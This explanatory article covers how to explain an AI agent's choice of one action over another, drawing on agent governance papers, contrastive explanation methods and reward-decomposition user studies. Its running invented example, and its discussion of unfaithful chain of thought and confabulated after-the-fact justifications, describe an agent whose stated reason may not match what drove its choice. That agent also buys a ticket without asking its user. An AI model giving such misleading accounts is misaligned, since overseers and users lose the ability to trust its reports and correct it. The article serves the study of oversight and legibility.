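# Explaining why an AI agent chose one action over another: faithfulness and quality

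## What an agent chooses between and what its user sees

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as searching the web, filling in forms, editing files or spending money on someone's behalf. At each step it takes one of several possible actions. Explaining that choice means saying why the agent took one action rather than another, which matters to anyone who has to approve, correct or account for the action. Many agents already display reasons beside their actions, but a displayed reason can sound convincing and still have little to do with the process that produced the choice. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the reason matches that process.

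No sharp line separates agents from other AI systems. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, treat "agenticness" as a matter of degree: a system has more of it the harder its goals, the more complex its surroundings, the better it copes with the unexpected and the less supervision it needs. Staufer, Feng and colleagues, in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), needed a cut-off, because they were surveying products. To count, a system had to manage at least three tool calls on its own, work from a general request without step-by-step instructions, and have the power to change things on a computer and not merely read them. They documented 30 such products, seven of which advertise chores like forms, ordering and booking. (They also note that "choose", said of an agent, is shorthand for a computation and implies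 no human-like intention. The same goes for the word in what follows.)

### From a task to a single step

An agent works through a task in sub-actions, each a single step such as one search, one click or one message to the user. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write a run as a sequence:

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …)

Here sₜ is the agent's internal state at step t, aₜ is the sub-action it takes, and oₜ is the observation that comes back, such as the contents of a web page. Aₜ is the set of all sub-actions the agent could have taken at step t, including aₜ. Explaining a choice means explaining why the agent took aₜ rather than another option in Aₜ, but the sequence includes aₜ and not the other options. Aₜ is also usually enormous, since every phrase one could type into a search box makes a different sub-action. Chaduvula and colleagues therefore hold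 that explaining a step requires knowing the actions the agent considered and the state it was in, as well as which inputs were influential.

In most current agents, a language model picks the sub-action. This is a neural network that takes in text and generates more of it in small units called tokens. At each step, its input contains instructions from the user and the company that built the product, descriptions of the available tools, and the history of the task so far. A tool is software the model can call, and its description gives its name, when to use it, and the inputs it accepts. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions go into the model's instructions as text.

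Out comes ordinary text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request. Given the question of what the weather is in Paris, the model might return the tool name "get_weather" with "Paris" as the location. The model runs nothing itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the arrangement, the surrounding application runs the operation and sends the result back with the rest of the conversation, and the loop repeats for as long as the model keeps requesting tools. (For some tools, web search among them, the model's provider runs the loop on its own servers.)

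An agent's choice can therefore depend on any part of a long input, including parts the user never sees. OpenAI advises developers to state when the model should and should not use each tool, which makes sense only if these instructions influence the choice. Developers can also force a particular tool call or prevent all tool calls. When they force one, the agent uses that tool because of a setting, and no account of the model's thinking will reveal that reason.

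Many models also generate text before they act or answer. In this written reasoning, also called chain of thought, a model typically restates the problem, tries approaches and abandons some of them. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. It can come between tool calls as well as at the start, so a model may write a passage about each search result before taking the next step. The text becomes part of the input for whatever the model generates next, so it can influence the action, though it may not have done so in a given case.

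### An invented example: the museum ticket

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a museum ticket. The agent's search finds two sellers. A reseller, listed first, charges $44 and offers no refunds, while the museum's official site charges $48 and offers refunds. The agent could also ask the user which ticket to buy. It buys from the reseller and shows the user only the words "cheapest option".

The two-word explanation is true, since $44 is less than $48. But the agent may not have chosen by comparing prices. It may have taken the first result in the list and added the remark about price because it happened to fit, or a line in its instructions may have favoured that seller. All three processes would lead to the same purchase, and the agent could explain each with the same two words. The explanation also leaves out the refund and doesn't indicate why the agent didn't ask.

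The agent could ask the user which ticket to buy. Shavit and colleagues suggest that developers train or prompt agents to request clarification when they are uncertain what the user wants, especially where the answer may change the action. They add that an agent that asks too often becomes a nuisance and may pry into private matters. When the agent doesn't ask, they propose that it follow common-sense defaults. One is to assume that users would rather not spend money, which favours the reseller because it is $4 cheaper. Another is to take the least disruptive action that still achieves the goal, which arguably favours the ticket the user can return. The paper leaves open how to balance such defaults when they conflict.

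### What an interface can display

The trace is the record of plans, actions and accompanying text that an interface shows its user. It can contain quite different kinds of material, listed below with a hypothetical example of each for the ticket.

| Material | Where it comes from | In the ticket case | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model, before it acts | "Find sellers, compare them, buy one ticket" | States an intention |
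| Action log | The application, as each tool call runs | Search; open reseller's page; pay $44 | Records what the agent did |
| Raw written reasoning | The model, before the tool call | Several paragraphs about the two sellers | Records the text generated; asserts reasons |
| Summary of that reasoning | Usually a second model, from the raw text | "Compared prices and picked the lower" | Asserts reasons at second hand |
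| Answer to "why?" | The model, after the purchase | "The reseller cost less" | Asserts a reason |

Only the action log records what the agent did, and only if the software that runs the tools also writes the log. If the model writes its own list of completed steps, that list is only another claim. Raw written reasoning is an authentic record of the text that the model generated before acting, so people easily take it for a record of why the model acted, but it is only the model's claim about why.

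The caption "cheapest option" fits none of the rows neatly. It most resembles what another developer guide, Anthropic's *Thinking*, calls a progress update. This is a note on what the model has just found and will do next, written for the person watching and not as reasoning. OpenAI uses a similar category, "commentary", for messages that precede tool calls. Such notes come before the action, as reasoning does, but are written for a reader, like an answer to a question. When a developer turns on reasoning summaries for the Anthropic models that write progress updates, the summaries and updates arrive in the same format, so the application cannot distinguish them.

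Most users of the large commercial models never see the raw reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning tokens from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to keep rivals from training on the reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he objected that running a prompt without being able to see key details of how it was handled was a big step backwards.

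OpenAI still withholds raw reasoning tokens and supplies summaries only to developers who ask for them. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw text, which it says is to prevent misuse. A different model from the one doing the task writes the summary, which is off by default on the newest models. In Anthropic's consumer app, the summary appears in an expandable section labelled "Thinking". The exceptions are models whose weights anyone can download. For OpenAI's models of this kind, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks hosts to follow a convention that returns the raw reasoning by default.

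Products built on these models differ in how much they show users. Using public information up to the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that 10 of the 30 agents they studied gave detailed action traces with visible chain of thought, while 6 showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of the tool calls. Users of those 6 can read the agent's stated reasoning but can't check it against a detailed record of what the agent did. The count of 10 may be too high, because nearly all the agents studied run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so some of the chain of thought they display is probably a summary.

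### The warning in OpenAI's 2023 paper

Shavit and colleagues described the problem for agents before most of these products existed. They devote a section to legibility, which is how well a user can follow an agent's actions and internal reasoning. A user who sees the reasoning can notice when the agent is pursuing the wrong goal, debug the run later, and learn to trust the system where it deserves trust. Shavit and colleagues observed that agents built on language models can produce this reasoning in plain language, and called it "a convenient source of truth" about how the system chose an action.

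The next paragraph of the paper withdraws much of this. Chain-of-thought transparency "cannot yet be fully relied on", because early experiments by Lanham and colleagues had shown that models sometimes do not use their written reasoning, and a user who relies on it may get a false sense of security. It is hard to hold both positions in full. If a model sometimes does not use its written reasoning, that reasoning offers only hypotheses about the choice, which somebody still has to check.

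The amount of text is a separate problem. Agents were already producing thousands of words per action, and the paper warned that the text might grow beyond what a user could keep up with. It added that future systems might do better by reasoning in compressed forms that people cannot read. As an alternative to reading the text, Shavit and colleagues mentioned showing users the output of probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations. They thought these methods were still immature.

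They also didn't think a user could get around the difficulty by asking the agent. They wrote that an agent that has to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to produce confabulated reasoning, an invented account that passes for a memory. They cite a 2020 formal analysis of explanations and lies by Chakraborti and Kambhampati, not a test of language-model agents, so the warning was at that stage closer to a well-founded suspicion than to a finding. They recommended with more confidence a ledger of the agent's actions, accompanied by its reasoning for context. A ledger slows the agent less than requiring approval for every step, but it suits actions that the user can undo.

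The legibility section ends with six open questions. Should the companies that deploy agents have to show users the "internal monologue"? Should all agent reasoning, including messages between agents, have to be in natural language so that people can audit it? How could developers produce accounts more faithful to the logic the system really used? How could they make models reason more legibly? What design would let users understand the reasoning and act on it? How could a user pick out, from a long list of actions, the ones most likely to be mistaken? On the first question, the two companies have since moved away from disclosure, at least of the raw text. The other five remain open.

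### What people need the reasons for

An agent must give some reasons before it acts, because a person has to approve the action. Staufer and colleagues found that four of the agents they surveyed, all browser agents, ask for approval only before high-risk steps such as logging in and paying. ChatGPT Agent asks before checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet does not. Shavit and colleagues stress that approval means little unless the user understands what the action implies, and that a person who must approve many actions quickly may stop scrutinizing them. For the ticket, the user needs to know before approving that paying $4 more would make it refundable, which the explanation "cheapest option" omits.

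It matters more that the reason is true when the user wants to correct the agent. If the agent chose a purchase because of its price, the user can correct it by saying that a refund is worth a few dollars. If the agent cites price but actually chose the first result in the list, the user may give the same instruction without fixing the problem, and the agent may choose the first result again next week, even if it is the most expensive.

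Auditors review an agent's actions afterwards, and often did not watch the run. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend linking each stated intention to the matching tool call and its result, so that auditors can see where the agent did something other than what it said. In one of their experiments, a language model read the traces of an agent on 50 airline customer-service tasks, without knowing which runs had succeeded, and flagged violations of set criteria. It flagged the agent for losing track of the state of the task in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. (The sample is small, and those percentages fit 19 failures, while the paper's own tally of outcomes has 22.) This kind of analysis helps locate where a run went wrong, but it doesn't explain why the agent preferred one option to another. In the museum ticket example, it would find no discrepancy, because the agent said it took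 the cheapest option and did so. To learn whether price determined the choice, an auditor would have to change something, such as putting the reseller second in the list, and run the choice again.

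## Explaining why one action was taken rather than another

A user who asks "why the reseller?" about the museum ticket doesn't say what they expected instead. They may have expected the agent to buy from the museum's official site, or to ask before buying anything. An answer that addresses one of these expectations can fail to address the other.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton points out that many why-questions have the form "Why this rather than that?" He calls the alternative the foil. Which of an event's causes explains it depends on the foil. For example, a drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than in other years, while a failure to store food may explain why India has a famine when other countries don't.

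A contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P (the fact) happened and Q (the foil) did not. For an agent at step t, P is the sub-action aₜ and Q is another option in Aₜ. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, urged AI researchers to adopt this idea after surveying more than 250 social science publications on explanation. He concluded that people want to know why P happened instead of some Q, even if they don't mention Q. They also rarely expect a complete list of causes, and settle for one or two.

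### How the foil changes the answer

Lipton argues that to explain why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), a cause of the fact must also make the difference between the two. In many cases, this means that the cause is present for the fact and has no counterpart for the foil. In one of his examples, the philosopher David Lewis went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979. Monash's invitation explains his choice if Oxford didn't invite him. His good friends at Monash don't explain it, because he had good friends at Oxford too.

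Lewis's own rule was looser. He asked for a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lipton objects that if both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still satisfy this rule, since it helped bring him to Monash and would not have helped bring him to Oxford. But it wouldn't explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

Explanations of an agent's choice can easily have this fault. "The reseller had a ticket for the right day" names a real cause of the purchase, but if the museum had one too, it doesn't explain why the agent chose the reseller over the museum. The reseller's $4 lower price and its place at the top of the list each explain that choice if they were among its causes. The reseller's lack of a refund is also a difference, but it counts against the choice. Lipton leaves open what an explanation needs when differences work against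 each other. Someone overseeing an agent would presumably want both, as in "$4 cheaper, but no refund".

If the foil is asking the user, price explains little, because the agent could have asked first and still bought the $44 ticket. The reason has to be something that favoured acting over asking, such as an instruction allowing purchases under $50 without approval. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) retells a story with the same structure, in which the bank robber Willie Sutton, asked why he robbed banks, replied that that was where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other things, but not why he robbed at all, just as "cheapest option" explains why the agent bought from this seller but not why it bought without asking.

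### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) distinguishes contrastive questions from counterfactual ones, which are easy to confuse. A contrastive question asks why the agent did one thing rather than another, such as "Why the reseller rather than the official site?" A counterfactual question asks about a situation that did not happen, such as "What would the agent have done if the prices had been equal?" *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2024) describes a counterfactual explanation as one that identifies the past events that would have brought about the foil, meaning the alternative that did not occur.

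A true counterfactual can be a bad answer to a contrastive question. Suppose an agent bought tickets from a reseller rather than from the museum, and would have bought from the museum if the reseller had sold out. "The reseller had tickets left" doesn't explain the choice, because the museum had tickets left too. Counterfactuals are still good evidence for contrastive claims. If price made the difference, then making the prices equal should at least sometimes change the purchase.

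There are two main ways to build a contrastive explanation. One is to start with all the reasons for an action and remove those that aren't relevant to the foil. The other is to work out what would have happened if the agent had taken the foil, and compare the results.

### Filtering the reasons: goal-plan trees

Winikoff's method works by removing reasons from an explanation. It applies to belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs whose developers write out the goals, plans and conditions explicitly. He represents such a program as a goal-plan tree, in which each goal branches into sub-goals or actions, and the agent must either do all of them or select one. An explanation consists of three types of factors: desires (the goals an action served), beliefs (conditions that made options available or unavailable) and valuings (preferences for one available option over another).

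His example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get decent free coffee in Ann's office if Ann is there, or buy good but expensive coffee from a shop. Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent gets its own card and then gets coffee from the kitchen. The answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors. If the user adds "instead of a colleague's card", only two remain.

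| Factor | Type | With a colleague's card as the foil |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | Drops out, since either card serves this goal |
| It had its own card | Belief | Stays |
| A staff card was available | Belief | Drops out, since the kitchen requires one either way |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | Drops out, since it concerns where to get coffee |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Stays |
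| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | Drops out, since it concerns where to get coffee |

The method finds the point in the tree where the paths to the action and the foil separate. The explanation leaves out goals and choices above that point because both paths share them. It also leaves out the conditions of earlier actions, on the assumption that a user surprised by an earlier action would have asked about that one.

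How much this filter shortens the answer depends on the foil. Suppose the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of going to the shop. These paths separate at the top of the tree, and by Winikoff's definitions the filter keeps all six factors. Two of them, Ann's absence and the preference between cards, have nothing to do with the shop. Lipton's test would remove both, so the filter is cruder than his test.

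For Winikoff, a valid foil is an action that the agent did not do but could have done in place of the action in question. The two actions must belong to different branches of the same choice in the tree, and each must be able to come first in its branch. If the user doesn't name a foil, the method considers every valid one and keeps any factor that is relevant to at least one of them. Going to the shop is a valid foil here, so the method returns all six factors for a question that names no foil.

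Valuings need more caution than the other factors. When an agent selects one of several available options, the method reports that the agent valued it more than the rest. That would be false for an agent that takes the first result in a list. A developer can prevent this mistake in Winikoff's trees by marking the choice as ordered, so that the method reports no preference, but the developer has to know which kind of choice it is. Nobody writes such a tree for a language model, so a method of this kind would first need evidence of whether and how the model ranked its options.

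A related method needs only the agent's plans and a detailed log. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, find the plan behind the action and the plan that would have produced the foil, and list the conditions that only the foil's plan required:

Δ = Pre(π_F) \ Pre(π_R)

Here π_R is the real plan, π_F is the foil's plan, and Pre gives the conditions each plan needs, including the event that triggers it. The method then searches back through the log for the last event that made each condition in Δ fail. In one of the three test programs, a household robot orders beer online instead of getting one from the fridge. The explanation points to the moment when the robot stopped believing there was beer in the fridge.

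This could have worked for the museum ticket if the official site had been down, since the log would have contained the failed request. But both sellers were available. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that when nothing blocked the foil, their method can't always explain why the agent preferred one plan to another.

### Whether people do better with the shorter answer

Winikoff measured how much smaller contrastive explanations were than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees, each with at least 20 nodes, using every action and every valid foil. The median contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full explanation had more than about ten factors, so the difference increased with the size of the full explanation.

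He then tested the explanations on people. He analysed 104 of the 161 responses, after removing participants who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive explanations, and a third saw none.

Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust for the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. A later passage of the paper swaps the two medians for full explanations, but the contrastive medians are higher either way. Shown both versions side by side, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in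 the remaining two. They rated the two kinds about equally for quality.

Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, participants who read full explanations were less confident that the system had done the right thing than participants who read no explanation. Winikoff speculates that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. Both systems behaved sensibly throughout, so more trust was the better outcome. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a bad choice, which is what the buyer of the museum ticket needs.

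### Building the alternative: rerunning a planner

A system can work out what the foil would have led to instead of sorting through reasons. Krarup and colleagues do this for automated planners, programs that search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. They began by showing 15 people plans in three settings and collecting their questions. They classed 89.9% of the 168 questions as contrastive questions about particular decisions. That figure depends partly on the classification, because the largest group, with 75 questions, was "why is action A used in the plan, rather than not being used?", and almost any plain "why A?" could be read that way. Another 35 contrasted an action with a specific alternative.

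Their method has four stages:

1. The user asks a contrastive question, such as why the plan includes a certain action.
2. The system turns the foil into a constraint φ, such as "the plan must not include that action".
3. It adds the constraint to the planning model Π. Any plan for the restricted model, Π × φ, is also a plan for the original model.
4. The planner solves the restricted model, and the user compares the new plan with the old one.

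In a warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry move pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. The best plan takes about 20 units of time. A user asks why Jerry travels from shelf 4 to shelf 5, and to answer, the planner has to find a plan without that trip. If Jerry still carries its pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6, it must go round the ring the other way, which takes 16 units of travel instead of 9. The user can then add another constraint and compare again. If a rerun produces a better plan than the original, the user's doubt was justified. The user can also end the process by rejecting all the planner's proposals.

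For the museum ticket, a rerun that required the official site would show the user the refund they were giving up to save $4. It wouldn't reveal why the agent chose the reseller, since the two plans would be the same whether the agent compared prices or took the first result. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly explain how a planner arrived at a plan, because they don't depend on which planner made it.

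Researchers can force the agent to take the foil, the action it did not choose, to see what that action leads to. To find out what the choice depended on, they can change the circumstances, such as the order of the sellers, and let the agent choose freely.

### AXIS: a language model questions a simulator

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of change in AXIS, a system that explains the actions of simulated self-driving vehicles. Ordinary planning algorithms control the vehicles, and a separate system, a language model, writes the explanations.

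A user might ask why vehicle 0 moved to the left lane. The language model receives a description of the situation and chooses a query for the simulator. The query can add a vehicle, remove one, change what a vehicle does from a certain moment, or retrieve what a vehicle was doing. The simulator runs the changed scene, software turns the result into text, and the model drafts an explanation. This repeats for up to ten rounds, or until the model decides it has enough information. The model then writes a final explanation.

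In this scene, vehicle 1 had cut in front of vehicle 0 and was slowing down to turn. One query removes vehicle 1, and vehicle 0 then stays in its lane. Another forces vehicle 0 to stay in its lane, and vehicle 0 loses speed. With the simulator, the language model GPT-4.1 correctly wrote that vehicle 0 was avoiding vehicle 1, but without it the model gave the wrong cause, writing that vehicle 1 had moved ahead and created space.

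Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on ten driving scenarios. Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations, with no human participants. It compared each explanation with one written by experts and scored its correctness from 1 to 5. It also scored how satisfying and how complete the explanation seemed, and the paper combines these two scores into a preference score. Finally, it used the explanation to predict the vehicle's goal and next action. Each cell below gives the result without the simulator, then with AXIS.

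| Model writing the explanation | Correctness (1–5) | Goal predicted | Next action predicted | Preference (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% | 2.86 → 2.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% | 2.69 → 3.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% | 2.81 → 2.36 |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% | 3.19 → 3.15 |
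| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% | 3.33 → 3.37 |

Correctness rose for all five models, and goal prediction improved for four. Predictions of the next action got worse for three models, and so did preference scores. Without an explanation, the judge correctly predicted the goal 56% of the time and the next action 53% of the time, so some explanations didn't help with these tasks.

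The gains in correctness are probably somewhat inflated. For AXIS, the paper reports the explanation from whichever round the judge rated highest on correctness and preference combined, whereas the version without the simulator had no series of drafts to pick from. The standard errors are also large, at around 10 percentage points for the predictions. Still, the lane-change example shows a real advantage of letting a model run experiments, which is that it can use the results as evidence instead of relying only on what sounds likely.

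AXIS also requires a simulator that reproduces both the surroundings and the behaviour of the agents in them. A driving simulator can easily rerun a lane change, but an agent that shops on live websites can't buy the ticket it rejected just to test the alternative. Its developers would need a copy of the sites or recorded pages.

### A foil the user never had in mind

A contrastive explanation can be correct but answer a different question from the one the reader has. This seems to have happened in one scenario of Winikoff's study, in which a robot flips a pancake with a spatula when the first side is ready. The software used tossing the pancake in the air as the foil, so the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". But the explanation didn't mention tossing, and a reader who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment would want to know that the first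 side was ready, which the filter had removed. Participants preferred the full explanation in this scenario, and Winikoff suggests the mismatched foil as a plausible cause. He recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

Many methods choose the foil automatically. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), existing techniques commonly use the closest alternative that would change the system's decision. It argues that the foil should instead reflect what the person was thinking. In the museum ticket example, the closest alternative to buying from one seller is buying from the other. A user who is annoyed that the agent spent money without asking would learn that the reseller was $4 cheaper, but not why the agent didn't ask.

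Asking the user for a foil doesn't always solve this. Davies and Esfandiari note that the user may not know what the alternatives were, or how to describe them in the agent's terms. A user who doesn't know that the museum sells refundable tickets can't ask why the agent didn't buy one.

### A foil the agent never considered

Now suppose the user does ask, "Why did you buy it instead of checking with me?" The agent may have considered checking and decided against it, or it may have gone straight from the search results to the purchase without considering it. In the second case, an answer such as "I judged that you would want the cheaper ticket" describes a choice between buying and asking that the agent never made.

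Winikoff's method only partly avoids this problem. It treats a foil that isn't in the tree as invalid, so it doesn't give made-up reasons for rejecting that foil. But if the developer included asking as an option and nothing ruled it out, the method would report that the agent preferred buying, even if the program never compared the two. Rerunning a planner can handle an overlooked option, because the user can impose any constraint expressible in the planner's vocabulary. The comparison then shows what the option would have led to, which the user could easily mistake for the agent's reason for rejecting it.

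The system that writes the explanation can overlook alternatives too. AXIS did well on the five scenarios with normal driving but struggled with the other five, which involved irrational drivers or hidden vehicles. Gyevnár and colleagues found that the language models seemed to assume that every driver behaves sensibly, so they never asked the simulator what would happen if one did not. The explanations left out the irrational driving as a result. (All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well ask better questions.)

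An agent that overlooked an option needs a different correction from one that considered and rejected it. If the agent never considered asking the user before buying a ticket, telling it that refunds matter may get the user a refundable ticket next time, but the agent will probably still buy it without asking.

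## Where an agent's ranking of its options can be found

An agent can rank its options in a stronger or a weaker sense. In the stronger sense, it worked something out about each option, and its choice depended on how they compared. If the agent buying the museum ticket never considered asking the user, it didn't rank asking below buying in this sense. In the weaker sense, the agent would take some options more often than others if it faced the same decision many times. Every agent has a ranking in the weaker sense, including one that always takes the first search result.

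Where to look for a ranking depends on how the agent works. Some agents give each option a numerical score and choose the one with the highest. Others list options and compare them in text before acting. Many generate one tool call without writing down any alternatives, so their ranking exists only as probabilities inside the model, or as how often the agent picks each option when someone reruns the step.

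### Action values and their parts

The clearest rankings come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Many of these programs learn an action value, Q(s, a), which is an estimate of the total future reward if the agent takes action a in situation s and then acts as usual, with later rewards normally counting for less. The agent takes the action with the highest value, so anyone with access to the values can see how it ranks its options. But the values don't explain why one action scores 11 and another 10.

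Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the value into parts. The designer sorts rewards into meaningful types, and the agent learns a separate value Q_c for each type c. The parts add up to the whole:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to a₂, they subtract one set of parts from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

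They call the list of these differences a reward difference explanation. A positive difference is a reason for a₁, and a negative one is a reason against it. Suppose the ticket agent had learned values for price, refundability and speed of delivery. With invented numbers, they might look like this:

| | Price | Refund | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller | 7 | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Official site | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
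| Difference | +3 | −4 | +2 | +1 |

With three types, a person can take in the whole list. With ten or more, that gets hard, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It has a positive part, MSX⁺, and a negative part, MSX⁻, and takes four steps to compute:

1. Add up the sizes of all the negative differences. The total, d, is the disadvantage that the chosen action had to overcome. Here d = 4.
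2. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of positive differences whose sum is greater than d. Price alone gives 3, which is too little. Price and speed give 5, so MSX⁺ = {price, speed}.
3. Add up MSX⁺ without its smallest member. The result, v, is an advantage that just fails to be enough. Here v = 5 − 2 = 3.
4. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size is greater than v. The refund counts for 4, so MSX⁻ = {refund}.

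MSX⁻ shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is necessary. Without speed, the refund would have outweighed the price, and the agent would have bought from the museum. The answer "cheapest option" is therefore incomplete, even if price did count in the reseller's favour. A sufficient answer would be "cheaper and faster, which together outweighed the lack of a refund". This also gives a rule for the case Lipton leaves open, where some differences favour the choice and others count against it.

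The numbers also help users correct the agent's choice. The reseller's ticket scored only one point higher, so a user who cares slightly more about refunds than the agent assumed would want the other ticket.

In this example the minimal explanation includes all three types and saves nothing. If price had been worth 5 points more at the reseller instead of 3, price alone would have overcome the refund, and speed would have dropped out. (When every difference is positive, Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both sets are empty. Their formula, which requires a sum strictly greater than zero, would actually leave one reason in MSX⁺.)

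### Scores that decide the choice but get the future wrong

Scores like these can determine a choice and still be bad predictions. Juozapaitis and colleagues found this in an earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), which learns each part independently. After each step, HRA moves the value for type c towards

r_c + γ max_a′ Q_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum assumes that the agent will go on to do whatever is best for type c alone. Each part makes that assumption for its own type, and the agent can't satisfy all of them at once.

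This led the HRA agent to behave oddly in a small grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. Standing directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its separate values showed why. Taking the treasure would end the episode, whereas walking into the wall seemed to leave time to collect both the gold and the treasure. The value for gold included reward from a trip to the gold that the agent as a whole never made.

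Juozapaitis and colleagues fixed this by computing every part using the same next action, the one with the highest total value. They proved that the parts then converge to the correct values when the program stores them in a table. They had no proof for neural networks, but in the grid world the learned parts were almost exactly correct, while HRA's remained far from correct.

An HRA agent chooses an action by adding up the values from its parts, so a chart of those values correctly shows what decided the action. The chart is misleading only if the reader takes it as a forecast. For someone debugging the agent, the inaccurate forecast may be the most useful information in the chart.

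An agent's values can also be informative when they are correct. Juozapaitis and colleagues studied an agent that consistently landed a spacecraft safely in a game. The minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted mainly of speed and distance from the landing pad, although the researchers had expected the penalty for crashing to matter most near the ground. The designers had added rewards for speed and distance only to guide learning, but the rewards for the real goal hardly influenced the agent's decisions.

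### Whether people can use the scores

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran an early test of explanations on 124 people with no background in AI. At each of 14 decision points in a simple strategy game, participants predicted which of four targets an agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw no explanation. A second saw bars showing the value of each action by reward type, a third saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affected the values, and a fourth saw both the bars and the maps. At the end, all participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

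Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with none (p = .005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who saw bars did better than people who didn't (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086). The bars probably helped, but these results don't establish that they are enough on their own.

The agent also wrongly predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units even when it was attacking an enemy. During training it had sometimes attacked friendly units at random to explore, and its values still included the penalties for those attacks although it had since stopped making them. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, all of whom had seen the bars, but it is hard to see how anyone could have found it from the agent's actions, which looked sensible.

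More information also had drawbacks. At three decision points, the group given both explanations made the worst predictions and the group given none made the best. The group given both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Later experiments mostly support using the bars to identify an agent's priorities. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained driving and Pac-Man agents with different priorities, such as favoring speed over staying in the right-hand lane. They asked 127 people about the driving agents and 159 about the Pac-Man agents. In both settings, participants who saw bars identified the priorities significantly better than those who saw only videos of the agent, but they weren't correspondingly more satisfied or confident.

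Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Participants had to say whether an agent gives more weight to speed or lanes, and they could almost read the answer off a chart that shows a value for each.

Showing the consequences of actions alongside their scores helps further. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) made videos comparing what happened after the agent's chosen action with what would have happened after its second choice. Participants then judged which of two rewards the agent gave more weight to. The table gives the share of correct answers.

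| Explanation | First study (115 people) | Second study (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the agent, without explanation | 31% | Not tested |
| Outcome videos | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Both | 64% | 63% |

Each person in the second study saw all three explanations, and 26 of the 49 ranked the combination last. (They always saw it last too, so practice may have raised its score in that study, though not in the first.)

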